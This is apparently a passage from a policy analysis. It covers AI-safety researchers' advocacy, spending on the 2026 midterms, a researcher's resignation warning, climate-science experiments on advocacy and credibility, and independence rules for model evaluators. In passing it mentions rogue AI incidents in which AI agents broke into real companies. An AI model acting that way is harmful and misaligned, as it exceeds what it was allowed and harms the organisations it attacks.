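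Safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterms, while committees backed by the technology industry spent $27.9 million. The safety and populist committees had spent most of that $44.4 million before Coxon resigned. In late June, Fortune (2026) put spending by pro-safety committees at nearly $28 million, 63% of the final total. Public First Action, the main group on that side, said it had raised $80 million by then (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

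Some AI company employees spent their own money on the election while keeping their jobs. Gage lists Anthropic researchers among the donors to Public First's committees, and Anthropic and OpenAI staff among the backers of a smaller allied group. Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $40 million.

A backlash from OpenAI's staff also cost Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed committee, a $25 million donation, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). That outcome is easier to trace to insiders than anything Congress did. The lost donation's effect on the election is less clear, because the committee finished with more than $20 million unspent.

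The race that drew the most AI money shows how little such spending can achieve. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for a safe seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and three other AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million for him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so neither side got the result it wanted, though the safety side gained a likely ally.

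In November the safety and populist groups seemed to do much better. The two populist committees together tried to defeat ten candidates, and all ten lost. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the populists' targets were Republicans. Public First's results are more informative because it supported candidates of both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if voters chose by party and paid little attention to the candidates' views on AI.

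Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future's troubles above all on the rogue AI incidents and on voters' wish for regulation, which they think no amount of money could overcome. If they are right, money probably doesn't explain the other side's success either.

### What the polls can show

Polls confirm that voters cared about AI by November, but not that researchers were the reason. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so someone worried only about data centres raising her electricity bill could have answered yes. Local results suggest that this motive was strong, since voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states.

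A poll Transformer published in December found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In 2025, extinction had ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. Opinion may well have shifted in between, but the two findings cannot be compared directly because people can favour a slowdown for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or children.

To measure Coxon's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before 8 September and again within about a week, before Bengio's speech and the later resignations. Asking whether people had heard of Coxon would also help. Even a clear rise might fade by the time Congress voted, so the pollster would need to ask again some months later.

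### Earlier resignations and the question of timing

The News International argues that Congress ignored Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever when they gave similar warnings from 2023 onwards, and that Coxon made a difference because Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, confirmed his account within hours. But after Hinton left Google in May 2023, more than 60 senators attended Chuck Schumer's forums on AI that autumn, though they passed no law. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he gave no public warning and said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AI.

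Leike is the better comparison because he criticised his employer openly, had led alignment research there, and made a more specific complaint than Coxon's, that safety was taking second place. Congress still passed no AI safety law in response. Leike knew far more about alignment than Coxon, so expertise cannot explain why legislators reacted so much more strongly in 2026.

Several other things had changed by then. AI agents had broken into real companies, so the danger no longer sounded hypothetical. The leading developers were asking for rules, an election was eight weeks away, and Coxon had given up shares and spoken of death by the end of the decade. Hubinger's support probably mattered too, because it made Coxon harder to dismiss as one disgruntled employee. The two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference was decisive.

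If Hubinger's confirmation was what counted, the case gives alignment researchers less reason to leave their jobs than it seems to. Coxon had worked on pretraining, and Hubinger, the alignment researcher who made Coxon's warning credible, kept his job. Kokotajlo, Bengio and Miles are not examples of this either, since none of them gave up technical alignment research to become a full-time advocate. Any estimate of what a leading alignment researcher would achieve by doing so is still mostly a guess.

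The contrast between 2024 and 2026 suggests that a warning gets more attention soon after a visible failure. Coxon resigned seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An insider cannot choose when such a failure happens, but she can decide in advance what she would say and which measure she would ask for. This favours staying in a research job until one happens, provided that she would speak out then and that the company has not given her too much to lose.

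Legislators also need time to act while they are still paying attention. Coxon spoke when the public was ready to listen but Congress was about to recess. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in early October the Senate bill was still far from a deal, and that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the short session after the election to force through their own bill.

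Early 2027 looks more promising. Democrats take control of Congress in January, with several detailed bills already written. Many Democrats also want a select committee on AI, which Politico reported would have the power to compel testimony. A researcher who could tell the committee exactly what a company's tests had found, and which clause of a bill would have made the company act on those findings, might influence the law more than Coxon did, even if the researcher was almost unknown outside Washington.

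## Whether advocacy costs researchers credibility

Some researchers fear that if they campaign for a policy, people will stop believing them, including the lawmakers they hope to influence. Psychologists and economists have tested whether this happens to scientists in fields other than AI alignment, mostly climate science.

### Experiments on climate scientists

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed a group of Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The sample of 1,235 people was nationally representative, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. In the mildest version, Wilson only described new evidence. In others he weighed several policies, urged action without naming a policy, or argued for one specific policy.

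*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors, reported that Wilson seemed about as credible when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants as when he merely described evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned colleagues not to take it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

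Later experiments have found small effects in both directions. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral version, and others read one in which he told everyone to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers found the advocating professor slightly more credible but were no more inclined to change their gardens. The few who cared little about climate change tended to trust him less when he advocated. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, so advocacy was less likely to damage his credibility here than on a more divisive topic.

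*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that activism slightly reduced scientists' credibility. In the first study, 491 Americans compared a scientist who attends rallies and writes to politicians with one who explains research to the media. They rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who had been arrested for blocking a railway with one who only taught and did research. They rated the protester less favorably and also trusted the protester's whole field less. Participants in both studies judged both scientists, which makes small differences easier to detect but may also have drawn attention to the contrast.

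Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no loss of credibility in a study of 2,856 Americans who read a news article about a protest against offshore drilling. Readers trusted a scientist who joined the protest about as much as one who only endorsed it, and their trust in environmental scientists as a group did not change. However, no version of the article featured a scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest. Only 29% of those whose article included the scientist mentioned him when summarising it, so many may not have noticed him.

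*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on climate scientists. It found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or harms credibility, and the effects it did find were modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*.

Which policy a researcher advocates seems to matter more than whether they advocate one at all. Besides the nuclear result, Thürmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with newspaper articles, in which a climate scientist gained credibility by suggesting education campaigns but not by recommending regulation. Most AI safety advocates want regulation, so they probably won't gain trust by speaking out, even if they lose little.

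### Taking a party's side

The largest losses come from partisan politics. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the summary lowered Nature's ratings by 0.85 standard deviations for being well informed and by 0.63 for being unbiased. Biden supporters' trust rose by at most about 0.1. Neither group changed its mind much about the candidates.

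Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who read about the redesign asked for Nature's article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who read about the endorsement. The endorsement reduced trust most among Trump supporters who had not expected Nature to endorse anyone, which suggests they were reacting to new information about the journal and not just to a reminder of politics.

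Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Respondents rated strong Democrats 11% less credible than a neutral academic, and strong Republicans 39% less credible. The penalty was 7% for moderate Democrats and 9% for moderate Republicans. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment had found.

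Urging action on a problem therefore seems to do little harm to a scientist's credibility, and siding with a party does more, though no single experiment compared the two directly. A scientist can also look partisan without mentioning a candidate if the subject is associated with one party. In a further test by Alabrese and colleagues, Republicans found economists less credible when they merely shared research whose subject or findings clashed with Republican views.

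AI researchers who campaign for Democrats might gain a little credibility with people who already agree with them but lose it with Republicans they need to persuade. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' loss of trust in Nature's knowledge was about eight times as large as Biden supporters' gain. Any AI bill that Congress passes before January 2029 must avoid a Republican president's veto or win two-thirds of both chambers to override it.

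### How far the results apply to AI

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like these on AI researchers. AI safety is still less partisan than climate change, and bills on it have sponsors from both parties, so a researcher who supports one is probably in a position more like Wilson's than Nature's. This could change. For example, political opponents could use Anthropic researchers' election donations against them, even donations to committees that backed both parties.

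It is hard to know which AI policies resemble closing coal plants and which resemble building nuclear ones. Testing models before release sounds uncontroversial, and a worldwide ban sounds extreme. But voters in a December poll favoured a slowdown, so they might react more mildly to a researcher who asked for one than her colleagues expect.

The experiments also measured how people reacted to a few paragraphs about someone they would never meet. A congressional aide who talks to a researcher several times can see whether the researcher's predictions come true and whether she admits uncertainty. First impressions should matter less to the aide, but an exaggeration the aide later discovers could do more lasting harm to the researcher's credibility than these experiments could detect.

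Another difference is that Wilson had no financial stake in climate policy, while many AI company employees own shares in the companies they warn about. Even climate scientists face suspicion about their motives. In a 2016 Pew survey that *There is not one public* cites, only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. People have more obvious reasons to suspect someone whose employer may soon sell shares to the public.

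### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Critics accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. A week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested more specifically, in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so fast. Sam Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety, and Dario Amodei had suggested letting the largest AI companies coordinate openly to moderate their pace. There were also signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards organisation. Wimbish and Dayen called this "cartelization" and wanted the government to use existing laws instead of panicking.

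Coxon denied in his resignation post that the warnings were "a marketing stunt", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. He said that senior people soften their language in public, which, if true, is the opposite of what an advertiser would do. Evan Hubinger supported Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. That is an odd thing to tell investors, though it could still help a company argue that its rivals should slow down too.

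The companies have a financial interest in a slowdown, because an agreement that spared them from outspending one another could protect their profits and keep out newcomers. It could also reduce the danger. Joe Benton wants legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves, which a critic could call permission to form a cartel. A public body could address both concerns by setting the limits, as the draft SAFE AI Act would allow, instead of leaving the companies to agree on them in private.

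It is much harder to show that this interest explains why researchers speak out. MIRI was warning about superintelligence long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and it wants their frontier work shut down. Yoshua Bengio works for a non-profit. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, although he kept his OpenAI shares. The charge is more plausible against executives, who make the companies' decisions and own far more stock, but an executive who profits from a warning may still be right about the danger.

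### Horizon fellows and Christiano's appointment

Researchers who go into government face a different suspicion, that they represent their funders or their movement. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was funding fellows through Horizon to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network was shifting Washington's attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also feared that strict licensing would favour leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the foundation. Horizon denied using its fellows to push a policy agenda.

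The funding and the placements are well documented. Politico did not show that a funder had told a fellow what to advise, but a funder may not need to if the programme attracts people who already share the funder's concerns. The arrangement is common in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and in December 2023 Politico reported that large technology companies were supporting a group of the association's AI fellows. Congress has few technical staff, so an office that turned down every outside fellow would often have to rely on lobbyists for the same knowledge.

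Paul Christiano met objections before he started at the US AI Safety Institute. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some employees at its parent agency, NIST, had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. They feared for the agency's objectivity because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. They also complained that managers had rushed the hiring. Other critics pointed to his high estimates of the chance that AI would end in disaster.

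His defenders pointed to his technical record, and the government appointed him in April. VentureBeat's account relied on anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees objected. There was no public mass resignation, and he kept his post when a Republican administration took over, which suggests that officials with very different politics did not consider his views disqualifying.

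The critics objected to Christiano's beliefs and associations, and staying quiet about policy would not have prevented that. Neither dispute was mainly about lobbying for a law. An alignment researcher who has never campaigned may still look partisan to a colleague who thinks extinction risk is a distraction. Standards bodies are especially sensitive to apparent partisanship because companies and governments follow their technical advice partly because they believe it is impartial.

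### Conditions on outside evaluators

In late 2026 the practical dispute over independence is about who may evaluate the companies' models. The waiting period in the draft licensing conditions that ethanelasky heard about would apply even to former company staff who owned no shares in the company. The ban on money from funders linked to the companies could exclude any organisation that takes grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic.

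Such rules have a reasonable purpose. An evaluator who still owns shares in a company would lose money by reporting that its model is too dangerous to release. One who has friends there or hopes to return may be too lenient, and a bitter former employee may be too harsh. Readers usually cannot check an evaluation for these biases because they have not seen the confidential material it relies on.

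A waiting period wastes expertise because inside knowledge goes out of date. If its value halved every year, to take an invented rate, a one-year wait would waste half of it and a two-year wait three-quarters. ethanelasky worries that even a voluntary federal standard would give companies an excuse to pass over more experienced groups.

People involved in the drafting suggested to ethanelasky that a venture-backed start-up would be preferable to METR. But a business that depends on fees from AI companies has a strong reason to please them that a grant-funded non-profit lacks. Requiring evaluators to be for-profit would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another, unless the government chose and paid the evaluator for each model.

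The rule about funders is harder to judge. Moskovitz also funded MIRI, which wants to shut down the frontier work he invested in, so the groups he funds do not always support his investments. But MIRI's position is public, and people would notice if it softened, whereas an evaluator could be lenient in small ways that outsiders would not see.

Narrower rules could keep more of the expertise. A law could require evaluators to sell their shares in AI companies, disclose their funding and not evaluate models made by a recent employer. Someone who had just left Anthropic could then examine an OpenAI model, but she would first have to sell her Anthropic shares, because bad news about a rival might raise their value. Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell. Recusal also works less well for people with connections as broad as Christiano's.

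### Whether silence costs more

Some advocates argue that staying out of advocacy can damage credibility, because people who call AI an emergency but carry on with ordinary work sound as if they don't mean it. Nate Soares made a related complaint when he objected to the mild wording of *Pacing the Frontier*.

Some evidence on whether advocacy costs researchers credibility comes from climate science. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research by Attari and others, who found that people trust a climate scientist much less after learning that the scientist has a large carbon footprint. Thürmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which college students worried more about climate change after reading about an activist scientist than about one who only taught, and more still when the police had arrested the scientist for protesting. The students found the activist just as credible as the scientist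 who only taught, but most of them were left-leaning and already supported environmental action. In the larger sample that Dablander and colleagues tested, a scientist's protest did not change support for drilling.

A costly action is convincing because insincere people are less likely to take it. In terms of odds:

odds of sincerity after the action = odds before × (chance a sincere person would do it ÷ chance an insincere person would)

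Even an act that few sincere people would choose can be strong evidence of sincerity if far fewer insincere people would choose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts with even odds that a researcher is sincere. If half of sincere researchers and a quarter of insincere ones would warn the public and keep their jobs, such a warning raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If 20% of sincere researchers and 2% of insincere ones would resign and give up their shares, doing so raises the odds from even to 10 to 1, or 91%.

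Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, reacted to Coxon in roughly this way, remarking that people in technology don't usually quit because their product could end humanity, Common Dreams reported. But listeners who believe a researcher is sincere may still think she is mistaken, as one senior Democrat thought of Coxon. Giving up shares doesn't address that doubt, though experimental evidence might.

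The charge of inconsistency is also weaker against a safety researcher, who can say she stays to reduce the danger. Her silence is a problem mainly when officials take it to mean she is not worried. She could correct that impression by answering honestly when they ask, without becoming a campaigner.

### Trust among colleagues

Colleagues' opinions can matter more to a researcher's career than the public's. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, drew on 2018 interviews with 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who worried about advocacy most feared losing the trust of other scientists, who judge whether their research is sound. Some thought even a suspicion of bias could derail a career. Others felt a duty to warn the public, and some suspected that colleagues who complained of bias simply disliked the research's conclusions.

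There is no comparable study of alignment researchers, but some who speak out seem to keep their standing. Hubinger still leads a research team. Bengio, after years of public warnings, has raised large sums for a new research institute. Both were already eminent, so their experience may not reassure a junior researcher who needs references from people who disagree with her.

The risk to a researcher's credibility probably depends on how much of the work colleagues must take on trust. Anyone with the training can check a proof in agent foundations, whatever its author thinks about pausing AI development. Other teams can repeat an experiment if the researchers publish their code and the model is available. An evaluator's judgement that a confidential model is too dangerous is much harder to check, and a company that dislikes the result can point to her campaigning. Benton called publicly for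 stricter rules as he prepared to join METR, and a company could cite that against METR's findings even if he took no part in them. Evaluators therefore have a particular reason to publish their methods and decide in advance what result would count as dangerous.

One person's advocacy may also affect colleagues who never agreed to it. In Zhang's experiment, the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as it lowered their trust in Nature. Thürmer and colleagues found some damage to a protester's field, while Dablander and colleagues found none. Even a tiny effect can add up across a field. If a statement reduced trust in the speaker by one unit and in each of 600 colleagues by a hundredth of a unit, the colleagues' combined loss would be six times hers. Colleagues would also benefit if the statement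 led to a good law or made it easier to speak honestly.

Outsiders can seldom tell the field's members apart. Coxon worked on pretraining, but his warning shaped how politicians saw everyone who worries about AI safety, including alignment researchers who had stayed in their jobs and disagreed with him about what to do. Speakers can limit this effect by saying whom they speak for, as Samuel Marks did when he wrote about Anthropic in a personal capacity.

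Researchers can also present policies as options instead of demands. Messling and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may gain scientists public trust. The approach suits researchers who want to explain what different rules would achieve, but it is of little use to MIRI's leaders, who believe that only one option would keep everyone alive.
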